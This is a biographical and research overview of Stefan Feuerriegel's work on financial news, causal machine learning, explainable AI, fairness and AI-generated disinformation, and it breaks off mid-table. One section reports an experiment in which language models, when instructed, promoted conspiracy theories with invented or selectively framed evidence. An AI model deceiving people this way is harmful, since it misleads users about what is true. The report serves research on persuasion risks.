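# Stefan Feuerriegel: career, research and recognition

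## Education and academic posts, from Freiburg to Munich

Stefan Feuerriegel heads the Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Management at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) Munich. According to the LMU Munich School of Management, he is a full professor affiliated with both the school and the Faculty of Mathematics, Informatics and Statistics. He works on algorithms that help companies, hospitals and public bodies make decisions. He also studies how online content and generative AI affect people.

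His home field is information systems, which studies how organisations use computing and data and is usually taught in business schools. His entry in EconBiz, a library portal for economics, gives his profession as Wirtschaftsinformatiker, the German term for a specialist in this field. Much of his work relies on machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules. In recent years a large share of it has been causal machine learning, which estimates what an action would change, not only what is likely to happen. Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video on request. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind chatbots, is a generative AI model trained on large amounts of text.

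### Aachen and Freiburg

Feuerriegel finished a Master of Science at RWTH Aachen, a technical university in western Germany, in August 2011, according to the CV on the University of Freiburg's *Dr. Stefan Feuerriegel* page. The same year he joined Freiburg's Chair for Information Systems Research under Dirk Neumann. (A chair, in German universities, is a professorship together with its doctoral students and staff.)

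His early publications cover varied topics. The earliest paper listed on the bibliography page *Stefan Feuerriegel*, which covers computer science and neighbouring fields, dates from 2012 and is about demand side management, the practice of getting electricity users to shift their consumption. Two papers from 2013 are about numerical algorithms for parallel computers, and one from 2014 is about sending out rescue units after a natural disaster. The first listed paper on news, also from 2013, deals with commodity prices. News was the main topic by 2015, when five of the seven listed papers were about its tone and how markets respond to it.

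Neumann's chair was already interested in the subject. Earlier attempts to predict share prices from financial news had done barely better than guessing, so Hagenau, Liebmann and Neumann (2013) tried a richer representation of the text in *Automated news reading*.

Feuerriegel received his doctorate in October 2015. KrimDok's library record, *Feuerriegel, Stefan 1989-*, places the dissertation in Freiburg's faculty of economics and behavioural sciences but does not give its title, so his papers on financial text are the best guide to his doctoral years. He stayed at the chair as a research group leader until September 2017.

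### From company news to a decision

Much of this research used ad hoc announcements, which German rules require listed companies to publish as soon as they have news that matters to investors. Company executives must authorise each announcement, and it goes out through standard channels before the press may have it. The announcements are convenient for research because they are published at a known time and contain information new to the market, so a jump in the share price straight afterwards is plausibly related to them.

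A program then has to work out whether the announcement is good or bad news. This is called sentiment analysis, and the simplest version counts words from lists of positive and negative terms. But some words that sound bad in everyday English, such as "liability", are routine on a balance sheet. Feuerriegel, Neumann and their Freiburg colleague Nicolas Pröllochs found that hand-picked lists misclassify words in a financial setting, according to the University of Freiburg's *Finance Research Group* page, and they used statistical learning to generate finance dictionaries instead.

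In *Is Human Information Processing Affected by Emotional Content* (2016), Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann also examined which words investors respond to. They used statistical methods to identify the decisive words in financial news and concluded that emotional and uninformative wording significantly influences investment decisions. This is hard to establish fully from market data, because companies with poor results tend to use negative words, and investors may be reacting partly to the results.

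In *News-based trading strategies*, Feuerriegel and Prendinger (2018) examined how investors could use the tone of an announcement to decide what to do. Helmut Prendinger works at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, and the paper first appeared in the journal *Decision Support Systems* in 2016. The two researchers used English-language ad hoc announcements from January 2004 to the end of June 2011, a period long enough to keep the financial crisis from dominating the results. They excluded shares priced below €5, which tend to move erratically.

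Their system first gives each announcement A a sentiment score S(A), then applies a trading strategy to that score. The paper compares several strategies. The simplest buys the share if S(A) is above a positive threshold, short-sells it (sells borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) if S(A) is below a negative one, and otherwise makes no trade. To set the thresholds, they compared average returns at different cut-offs, and a cut-off at around the 10% quantile of the scores fell in a cluster of high daily returns.

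A second strategy adds momentum, the tendency of a price to keep moving the way it has been moving. The measure is the rate of change over a past interval δ:

RoC = (p(t) − p(t−δ)) / p(t−δ)

where p(t) is the closing price on day t. The combined strategy trades only if the news and the recent price movement point in the same direction.

Fixed rules like these cannot adapt to patterns that nobody wrote into them, so Feuerriegel and Prendinger also had a program learn the strategy. One version used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. For each past announcement, they calculated whether it would have been best to keep the current share, switch to the new one, or put the money in the market index. They then trained the forest to reproduce those choices from the sentiment score, the price changes of the share and the index, and a few other inputs.

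That approach treats each choice separately, but a trader who has just bought one share faces a different next decision from one who has not. The paper therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of actions by trial and error. Its variant, Q-learning, keeps a table of values Q(s, a), the expected payoff from taking action a in situation s. All the values start at zero, and the program updates them as it runs through the historical ups and downs. The resulting policy is to pick the action with the highest value in the current situation.

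The benchmark was the CDAX, an index of shares on the Frankfurt Stock Exchange. It gained 50.99% over the period, or 5.65% a year, with a daily volatility of 0.013. Trading on momentum alone was much more volatile, at 0.045. Spreading the momentum strategy over 20 shares reduced volatility to 0.020, but the average daily return was only 0.022%. Feuerriegel and Prendinger concluded that their system could successfully turn news into investment decisions, and that adding price momentum to the news raised profits.

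It is unclear how much investors can rely on these simulated profits. The authors argued that the profits should last because they come from new information reaching the market, not from a hidden pattern that would vanish once others spotted it. But the efficient market hypothesis, which they cite in support, also implies that prices absorb public news quickly. The profit therefore depends on trading before the price has finished adjusting, and that window should shrink as more investors run similar programs. Choosing a threshold by looking at past returns also tends to make simulated results look better. The authors were more careful about trading fees than much of the earlier literature, which they criticised for leaving them out.

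Two related papers used the same material for other purposes. *Improving Decision Analytics with Deep Learning* (2015), from two months before the doctorate, used deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to predict whether a share would rise or fall after a disclosure. For *Long-term stock index forecasting based on text mining of regulatory disclosures* (2018), the researchers collected 80,813 announcements from July 1996 to April 2016 and forecast whole indices instead of single shares. Models that used the text reduced the errors in long-run forecasts.

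Feuerriegel continued to work with his Freiburg collaborators after the trading research ended. The University of Freiburg's *Publikationen* page lists a 2023 article on how people process fake news, by Feuerriegel, Neumann, Pröllochs and two others. A 2025 paper on predicting startup success with an LLM, again with Pröllochs, is listed on the page of the University of Giessen's *Professur für Betriebswirtschaftslehre XI*, a professorship for data science and digitalisation.

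### Zurich

In October 2017 Feuerriegel became an assistant professor at ETH Zurich and head of its Chair of Management Information Systems. The post was tenure-track and could lead to a permanent professorship. He remained connected to the University of Freiburg as an affiliated research fellow, according to the university's notice *Stefan Feuerriegel has been appointed as assistant professor at ETH Zurich*.

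His profiles from the Zurich years describe the group's work differently. His biography on Coursalytics, a site for executive courses, names data-driven health management as a key area, while his BRINK News author note gives AI for management, which is close to the name of his later institute. The Coursalytics biography also lists four research stays, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas at Austin, the University of New South Wales in Sydney, and the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. The trading paper gives both Freiburg and the Tokyo institute as his address.

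### The institute in Munich

Feuerriegel took over the Munich institute in August 2021. Martin Spann, the dean, announced the appointment that October in the faculty magazine, LMU Munich School of Management's *Insights* (2021), and placed the institute in the faculty's cluster for information systems and digital business. In a welcome interview in the same issue, Feuerriegel said that the offer had come at exactly the right time and would let him work even more across disciplines. He argued that new ideas need unconventional thinkers from different fields, and he builds his teams on that principle. His team's research would cover AI for companies, public organisations and health care.

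The institute's stated mission is to solve relevant management problems with data science, develop new AI algorithms, and evaluate what the resulting tools add in management practice. This evaluation matters for a group in a business school because an algorithm can outperform others on a test dataset and still be of no use to the company that installs it.

LMU Munich School of Management explains the double affiliation on the institute's home page by noting that AI rests on algorithms, programming and data analysis. The institute therefore also wants students from mathematics, informatics and statistics to apply for master's theses and doctoral positions, which makes the affiliation partly a way to recruit. LMU Munich's *Prof. Dr. Stefan Feuerriegel* page lists him among the mathematics faculty's associated members, a separate category from its professors. The business school remains his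 main base. He told the faculty magazine that his courses teach business students the mathematics behind the most important AI algorithms and require them to know how to program.

Feuerriegel's publication record suggests that he changed fields gradually, starting before his title changed from management information systems in Zurich to AI in management in Munich. In computing, conference papers count for as much as journal articles, so the choice of conference shows which community a researcher is addressing. Much of his Freiburg work appeared at the large information systems conferences, but the *Stefan Feuerriegel* bibliography lists no papers there after 2018. While in Zurich, he had a paper at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing by computer, in 2018 and one at KDD, the equivalent for data mining, in 2019. Papers at the big machine learning conferences followed after the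 move to Munich, at ICML in 2022 and at both ICLR and NeurIPS in 2023.

Feuerriegel continued to publish in information systems, including in the *Information Systems Journal* in 2022 and the *European Journal of Information Systems* in 2024. *AI as co-driver* (2025), an interview for LMU Munich's research magazine, still describes him as a business information systems expert. In it, he says he spends much of his time telling students and managers "all the things that AI cannot do", because work with AI goes well only after expectations have come down.

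His inaugural lecture on 21 June 2023, "Human or AI: Who emerges as the winner?", took a more playful approach to the same theme. He set an imaginary team of machines against a team of people, according to LMU Munich School of Management's *Traveling the world in slippers* (2023). The machines led at half-time, but the people, who turned out to be his own institute, won.

Feuerriegel was a visiting scholar at Stanford University in 2024 and at the Cambridge Centre for AI in Medicine in 2025.

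## Algorithms for decisions in business, medicine and public policy

Feuerriegel's trading programs had an advantage over most decision tools. A small investor hardly moves the share price, so historical prices show what would have happened whether or not the investor had bought. A prescribed drug, however, may change the course of an illness, and nobody sees how the illness would have gone without it. Much of the research at his Munich institute deals with this harder kind of decision.

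### Predicting a risk or estimating an effect

Doctors can use conventional machine learning to predict which patients are at high risk of diabetes, but not whether a drug would lower that risk. Feuerriegel, Dennis Frauen and colleagues explained this difference to medical readers in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024). Frauen was one of four co-authors from LMU Munich. Co-authors from other institutions included Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge and Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School.

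Changing one input of an ordinary prediction model can give the wrong estimate of a decision's effect, because the decision may change other inputs too. Suppose a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, and a model predicts diabetes from smoking and body mass index. If the doctor compares the predicted risk with and without smoking at the patient's current body mass index, the answer will be wrong, because stopping smoking also changes body mass index.

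What the doctor needs is the treatment effect. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. For people with features x, such as age and medical history, the effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where E stands for the expected value, or average. Each person either gets the treatment or does not, so the records contain Y(1) or Y(0) but never both. Collecting more records does not solve this, because one of the two outcomes is missing for everybody.

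In an invented example, a clinic can treat 100 people from one of two groups. Treatment lowers the risk of a disease from 40% to 38% in group A and from 20% to 8% in group B. A program that ranks people by risk picks group A and prevents 2 cases, while one that ranks them by the effect of treatment picks group B and prevents 12.

One simple way to estimate such effects is to train almost any type of machine learning model on treated patients and another on untreated ones, then take the difference between their predictions for each new patient. Flexible models can capture complicated differences between patients but need a lot of data, and Feuerriegel and colleagues note that plain linear regression is often better for small samples.

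Doctors can check a risk prediction by waiting to see what happens, but an estimate of how a treatment affects an individual is difficult to check with any model because nobody observes the actual effect. Researchers have therefore mostly tested these methods in simulations, which do not fully capture how real diseases behave.

### Causes missing from the records

The main objection to causal machine learning is that the data may omit factors that affect both the treatment and the outcome, known as unmeasured confounders. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average. Ordinary hospital records reflect doctors' choices, perhaps made for reasons they never wrote down. Income is a possible confounder, since richer patients may have better access to a treatment and also follow it more closely. Unmeasured confounding can make an estimated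 effect too large or too small, or even give it the wrong sign.

Group B from the invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose half its members are frail, but the records do not show it. Treatment lowers the risk from 30% to 12% for frail people and from 10% to 4% for the others, so the group's average risk still falls from 20% to 8%. Doctors treat 95% of the frail people and only 5% of the others. As a result, 11.6% of the treated fall ill, against 11.0% of the untreated, and a very effective drug looks slightly harmful. A hospital that gave out a slightly harmful drug at random could have exactly the same records, so it is impossible to tell from the records alone which of the two drugs was used.

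To deal with hidden confounding, the group uses causal sensitivity analysis, which calculates a range for the effect instead of a single number. The analyst assumes a limit on the strength of the confounding, then works out the smallest and largest effects that fit both the data and the limit. The method goes back to a 1959 study which showed that hidden factors could not fully explain the effect of smoking on cancer.

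Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, used a common way of setting this limit, the marginal sensitivity model. Let e(x) be the probability that a person with recorded features x gets the treatment, and e(x,u) the probability once the hidden feature u is also known. The model assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] · [(1 − e(x,u)) / e(x,u)] ≤ Γ

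The hidden feature can change the odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding.

Suppose an analyst studies group B with Γ = 2. If the untreated people had received the drug, their risk could have been anywhere from half to double the 11.6% among those who did receive it. The same reasoning applies to the treated people's risk without the drug. The drug's effect could therefore range from a fall in risk of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 9. The analyst can see from this range that the drug may help, but the range excludes the true fall of 12 points because the doctors' preference for frail patients corresponds to a Γ of 19. With Γ = 19, the range includes the true effect but runs from a fall of about 47 points to a rise of about 48.

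So the bounds are only as good as the choice of Γ. Feuerriegel and colleagues suggest asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be, compared with a known one such as age, to overturn the result. They concede that this requires medical knowledge that may not exist.

A doctor has to choose a treatment even when the range is wide. The method of Hess and colleagues looks for the treatment rule with the best average outcome in the worst case that Γ allows. In simulations with weak hidden confounding (Γ = 2), this caution made the new method perform worse than the better of two ordinary methods. It scored −1.12 relative to a random rule, where lower is better, while the ordinary method scored −1.31. At Γ = 6, the new method scored −0.89, well ahead of an earlier robust method (−0.40) and the better of the two ordinary methods (−0.18).

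They also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. To create hidden confounding, they dropped 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then deleted blood pressure from the training data. Because the trial was randomised, they could still estimate without bias how well each learned rule would have worked. Their method found the best rule overall, at Γ = 24, and did worse at very small values of Γ. It is a good test, but the researchers created the confounding themselves, while a hospital would not know what was missing from its records.

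Sensitivity analysis is also slow, since most methods start again whenever the analyst changes the dataset or Γ. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a neural network to predict the bounds directly. They needed many examples with known bounds, so they generated artificial datasets and solved a series of optimisation problems of the form

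maximise Q − λΔ

where Q is the average outcome under a treatment, Δ measures the strength of the hidden confounding, and λ sets the penalty for it. Lowering λ step by step traces the upper bound as it widens, and putting a minus sign before Q gives the lower one. Starting each problem from the previous solution made the process 1.9 times as fast.

The network trained for less than 20 hours on 10,000 artificial datasets and then needed about three seconds to produce bounds. On new artificial data much like the training data, its 90% intervals contained the true upper bound 90.3% of the time and the true lower bound 89.5% of the time. At that speed, analysts could try many values of Γ instead of running one check at the end of a study, though they would still have to decide which values are plausible.

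### Dividing up aid for HIV

Public policy has the same problem with fewer data points, because the number of countries is limited. *Causal Machine Learning for Cost-Effective Allocation of Development Aid* (2024), by Milan Kuzmanovic and Tobias Hatt, then at ETH Zurich, with Frauen and Feuerriegel, examines how to divide a fixed budget for fighting HIV. The study was presented at the KDD data mining conference and grew out of a collaboration with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors development aid.

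The data cover 105 countries, which together received more than $5.2 billion in HIV aid in 2017. The researchers measured the yearly percentage fall in each country's HIV infection rate. They trained their model on data from 2016 and made predictions for 2017, accounting for features such as national income per person, population and maternal mortality. Because aid can take any value, they estimated a curve for each country showing the expected fall in infections at different amounts of aid.

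With 105 countries, few of them alike, some combinations of country and aid volume hardly occur. The method deals with this in three steps. First, a neural network compresses each country's features into a shorter list of numbers, z, and tries to remove whatever would predict how much aid the country gets. Second, the method builds a "synthetic twin" for the country, a weighted mix of real countries that resembles it but received a different amount of aid, ã. It chooses the weights w to

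minimise ‖z − Zᵀw‖² + α‖w‖₁, subject to Aᵀw = ã

where Z holds the compressed features of all the countries and A their aid volumes. The first term makes the twin similar to the country, and the second keeps the weights small. Third, a fairly simple statistical model learns the curves from the real countries and the twins together.

The curves differ a lot between countries. Mozambique received $402 million, and the model predicted that with another $50 million its infection rate would fall by 7.76% a year instead of 6.94%. For Congo, which received $145 million, the same addition would only change the yearly fall from 4.15% to 4.29%.

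The researchers then searched for the division of the 2017 budget with the fewest predicted infections. Under this division, Zambia would receive $366 million more and Nigeria $329 million more. Predicted new infections fell from 1.49 million to 1.44 million, a reduction of 3.3% ± 1.8%, or about 50,000 cases.

That figure is probably optimistic, because the same model proposed the new allocation and estimated its benefits, and a search for the best allocation tends to favour countries where the model overestimates the effect of aid. On actual infection rates, the model's prediction error was 0.076, hardly better than the 0.078 of a linear model. On partly simulated data, where the true curves were known, its error was at least 23% lower than that of competing methods. Hidden confounding is also a concern here, although the researchers report that their curves remained stable under small amounts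 of it.

Kuzmanovic and Hatt do not present the allocation as optimal, since sanctions and political aims also affect where aid goes. They also did not test it in the field. Aid decisions take years to show results, and the model's contribution would be hard to separate from the judgement of the officials using it.

### Whether explanations help

Officials and doctors who use such tools have to know when to ignore them. Explainable AI is a set of methods that help people understand how an AI system turns its inputs into an output. Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For more complex models, methods produce an explanation afterwards, such as a heatmap highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most.

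In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether heatmaps help people who use AI at work. Feuerriegel and Simon Schallmoser were at LMU Munich, and Julian Senoner, Bernhard Kratzwald and Torbjørn Netland were at ETH Zurich. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, each looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the AI, and a randomly chosen part of each group also saw a heatmap.

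The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on healthy and faulty cases. Without this balancing, people could have scored well by approving everything, since only 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion.

| Average result | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
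| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays. In both experiments, people who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone, while people with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI. The heatmaps did not slow people down.

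Senoner and colleagues expected explanations to make experts more willing to follow the AI when it is right and to overrule it when it is wrong. The factory results fit both expectations. The radiologists with heatmaps followed more correct predictions but also overruled fewer wrong ones. Their better overall score came from fewer false alarms, and they found no more lesions than those without heatmaps. This is a reason for caution in hospitals, because a convincing heatmap may also lead radiologists to accept the AI's mistakes.

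It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from understanding the AI. A heatmap on a circuit board shows the worker where to look, which would help even someone who knew nothing about the model or the product. When the researchers repeated the factory task with non-experts recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, close to the 7.7 points for the factory workers.

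### Fairness

An accurate program can still treat some groups worse than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reviews how this happens and how companies can detect it. Maria De-Arteaga and Maytal Saar-Tsechansky work at the McCombs School of Business in Texas, where Feuerriegel once had a research stay.

Sometimes the program predicts the wrong thing. One American health care algorithm was supposed to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted costs instead. The health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm wrongly rated the Black patients as healthier. Causal methods can have the same problem, since an accurate estimate of a treatment's effect on costs may reveal little about its effect on health.

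The review describes three common ways to compare groups, which can be illustrated with loans. Statistical parity means the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group. Equalized odds means approval rates are the same across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Predictive parity means the same share of approved borrowers repays in each group. Statistical parity doesn't account for whether people repay, which is a weakness when repayment rates differ between groups.

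De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that no standard test can certify a system as fair, because the right measure depends on the decision. They argue that companies are often mistaken or short-sighted when they assume that fairness must reduce performance. In the health care case, a better measure of need would have been fairer to Black patients and helped the program find the sickest people.

### What managers can expect

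In the March 2025 interview with LMU Munich's research magazine, Feuerriegel also said he lowers managers' expectations of AI by telling them that his team uses linear regression, which they learned in their second semester. He wants them to see AI as "just a bit of math" combined with computing time and good data. He also asks companies to define their problem before his team develops an algorithm for it.

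Feuerriegel wants people to make the final decision. He already held this view in July 2022, when LMU Munich's *AI in management* (2022) carried the headline "AI can make predictions but not decisions". AI models have improved greatly since both interviews, so some of the limits he described may no longer hold. But he would leave mergers and closures to managers because these decisions raise legal and ethical questions, and more capable models do not remove those questions.

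Feuerriegel also said that his team gives companies "two crystal balls", one showing the effects of a decision and the other what happens if they avoid it. These correspond to the potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0). The image suggests more certainty than his group's research on hidden confounding supports, because with hidden confounding the effect can often be estimated only as a range.

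## Research and public views on disinformation and generative AI

Feuerriegel has warned publicly that generative AI helps people mislead others.

Disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. A person who invents a story about a rigged election spreads disinformation, while a reader who believes the story and forwards it makes an honest mistake. The text is the same in both cases, so the wording alone is not enough to tell them apart.

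### The 2023 warning

In *Research can help to tackle AI-generated disinformation*, Feuerriegel, DiResta and colleagues set out the problem for behavioural scientists. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the article in November 2023 as a comment, a short piece that argues a position rather than reporting new data.

The seven authors come from several fields. Renée DiResta was at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Josh A. Goldstein was at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Srijan Kumar is a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Michael Tomz is a political scientist at Stanford. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen studies human judgement at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Nicolas Pröllochs, who worked with Feuerriegel in Freiburg, is now at the University of Giessen's department of business and economics.

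The comment opens with fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest, which circulated in March 2023. Fakes are not new, so it then explains what generative AI changes. The technology can produce many versions of a false story in several languages. It can make a fake image in seconds, where a person would need hours or days, and using it takes no special skill. It also lets a campaign tailor messages to people's age, religion, politics or personality without knowing much about their culture.

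These changes make some old tactics easier. Russia's Internet Research Agency has long used hundreds of accounts to distract people from inconvenient stories. With AI, such accounts can also hold conversations, which makes them harder to recognise as automated. Fact-checkers still need a lot of time for each story.

The comment also covers how people decide what to trust. Many look for flaws in the content, such as spelling mistakes or misplaced shadows. Generative AI makes few such mistakes, so their absence proves little. The authors expect people to rely more on clues from outside the content, such as who published it, whether known sources support it, and who else reads it.

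They do not claim to have a solution. Labels for AI content depend on honest users, and detection programs raise false alarms and will probably fall behind new models. Watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as AI-made) work only if many companies agree on them. Training people to spot disinformation could backfire if they learn to doubt everything instead of telling true from false.

The authors therefore call for research on outside clues that are easy to understand and hard to fake, and on whether warnings, training and AI-written corrections work. They also want causal studies of how AI content affects what people believe and do, to guide policy. Feuerriegel's group has taken up some of these questions. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) lists later papers by him on people's willingness to share AI-generated fake news, the persuasive power of LLMs, and training people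 to spot deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of real people).

Feuerriegel was blunter in *Artificial intelligence* (2023), an interview that LMU published on the same day as the comment. He said that fakes would soon have no telltale signs in their content. He worried less about private individuals using ChatGPT, who rarely have the reach or desire to influence many people, than about governments in non-democratic countries. He pointed to the effort that had gone into pro-Russian propaganda during the invasion of Ukraine.

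He proposed three countermeasures:

- Platforms should take responsibility, because they can see whether a person or a program is behind a post. They should filter out more fake news and remind users to check what they read.
- The public needs training in media skills that covers AI disinformation and keeps up with the technology.
- Politicians should regulate, though he called this a "prickly topic" because the rules can conflict with freedom of speech.

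The first proposal makes full use of information that only platforms have. Its weakness, which Feuerriegel recognized, is that a fake that Twitter filters out can still go viral on WhatsApp.

### Whether false arguments persuade people

Disinformation has to be seen and believed to do harm, and it spreads further only if people pass it on, so cheap production does not by itself make it more harmful. The comment mostly describes what AI could make possible, and it acknowledges that the effects on people still need testing.

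Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, none of whom had worked on the comment, tested belief directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four online experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part. Each participant then discussed the theory with a language model, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

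The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments. The fourth compared four newer models with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
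|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The fourth of the newer models, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to mislead. It usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14.0 points.

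These results support the comment's concern about one-to-one conversations. On average, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, and participants had no reliable way to check its claims during the conversation. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the arguments against them). Over all four experiments, however, participants thought slightly better of the models that argued against the theories.

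In his interview, Feuerriegel had warned of actors who build their own tools without safeguards. Such actors would have had little need for custom tools, because standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations in which the researchers told it to.

The experiments also show that false claims are not always needed to shift belief. Claude made false claims less than half as often as Grok when promoting a theory (40.7% against 82.1%), yet it shifted belief by about as much. Even the model restricted to accurate arguments raised belief somewhat, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The 2023 comment's broad definition of disinformation, as content that someone spreads with intent to deceive, can cover such arguments. Fact-checkers who test one claim at a time would miss much of this kind of deception.

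The results on sharing are more reassuring. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

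Corrections also worked in the first experiment. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief to 5.8 points below where it had started. That is encouraging for the AI-written corrections that the comment proposed, but participants received their correction immediately, whereas Feuerriegel said in his interview that human fact-checkers need up to 24 hours.

Overall, the experiments support the warning about persuasion in private conversations more than the fear of large numbers of false posts. The participants were undecided and agreed to talk to a chatbot, usually for five to ten minutes, whereas a false post in a crowded news feed gets far less attention.

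### Who sees political ads

How many people see a message depends largely on the platform's algorithm. Feuerriegel's group studied this with political ads, which need not be false but pass through the same opaque systems as disinformation. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) analysed 81,549 ads from the 2021 German federal election. Dominik Bär was Feuerriegel's doctoral student, and the other authors were Francesco Pierri, Gianmarco De Francisci Morales and Feuerriegel. The article appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024.

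The ads cost €9.8 million and were shown more than 1.1 billion times. Meta, which owns both platforms, supplied data on each ad's cost range, its intended audience, and the age and gender of the people who saw it. This let the researchers compare the audience each party targeted with the one it reached. Nearly all parties reached more men than they had targeted, especially the far-right AfD, and only the Greens reached more women.

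They also calculated how often an ad appeared for each euro spent. The average was 127 times, compared with 36 for the Greens and 203 for the AfD. In LMU's *How the Meta algorithm influences election advertising* (2024), Feuerriegel spoke of "clear systematic bias" and suggested that the AfD's inflammatory topics attract attention, which the algorithm may reward.

The gap is large, but its cause is less certain. Green voters have above-average incomes, so other advertisers may also be competing for them and driving up the price. To account for such differences, the researchers trained a random forest to predict each ad's reach per euro from its targeting, timing, tone and other features. AfD ads got only 2.8 more appearances per euro than predicted, while ads from the FDP, a pro-business liberal party, got 12.8 more. This pattern does not suggest an algorithm that simply favours populists,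 but it does not rule one out, because the model's inputs also included the party that placed each ad, and its predictions could therefore already reflect part of any advantage.

The model explained only 40% of the variation in reach. The researchers took this as a sign that Meta's published data leave out important factors, including detailed prices. Their call for more transparency is better supported than any claim about which party benefits.

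In a follow-up, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 ads from 25 EU countries before the 2024 European elections. They looked only at ads that did not target men or women specifically. After accounting for content, timing and targeted age groups, they found that men's lead over women in the audience was 6.2 percentage points larger for populist parties, equivalent to an audience of about 57% men instead of 54%. The algorithm may be responsible, but men may also respond more to these ads.

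### The collaboration with Nicolas Pröllochs

Bär and Feuerriegel also studied whether social media ads affected the 2021 election result, in a 2025 article with Pröllochs. By then Pröllochs and Feuerriegel had been publishing together for about a decade. In Freiburg they had examined how investors react to the wording of company news. They later studied similar questions about social media, where people react by sharing or replying instead of trading.

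MCML's list shows that Feuerriegel's topics have moved far from finance. The papers from 2023 alone cover true and false rumours, Russian propaganda during the invasion of Ukraine, and supporters of the QAnon conspiracy theory on the platform Parler. A 2024 paper examines how hate speech goes viral. The 2023 comment thus drew on Feuerriegel's existing research into how false and hostile content spreads.

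### Working with a language model

People who use a language model for their own work face a milder version of the same problem, because its text reads well even when its content is poor. Feuerriegel co-authored two experiments that tested whether presenting the model's help differently leads to better results.

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel asked 486 people in Britain to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. They randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, and all the AI conditions used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They presented the study at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers.

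In the "model-led" condition, participants typed an idea of up to ten words and the AI rewrote it. Participants did more of the work in the two "human-led" conditions. In one, the AI made suggestions. In the other, it offered analogies from other fields, then asked questions about the idea the participant had picked. The remaining groups used an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

Four experts from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. To measure diversity, the researchers converted each idea into a list of numbers, v, that represents its meaning, and calculated

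diversity = 1 − cos(v, m)

where m is the average of all the other ideas in the same condition. A higher value means that the idea is less like the rest.

| Condition | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1–7) | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 40.9 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60.0 |
| AI makes suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58.3 |
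| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50.0 |
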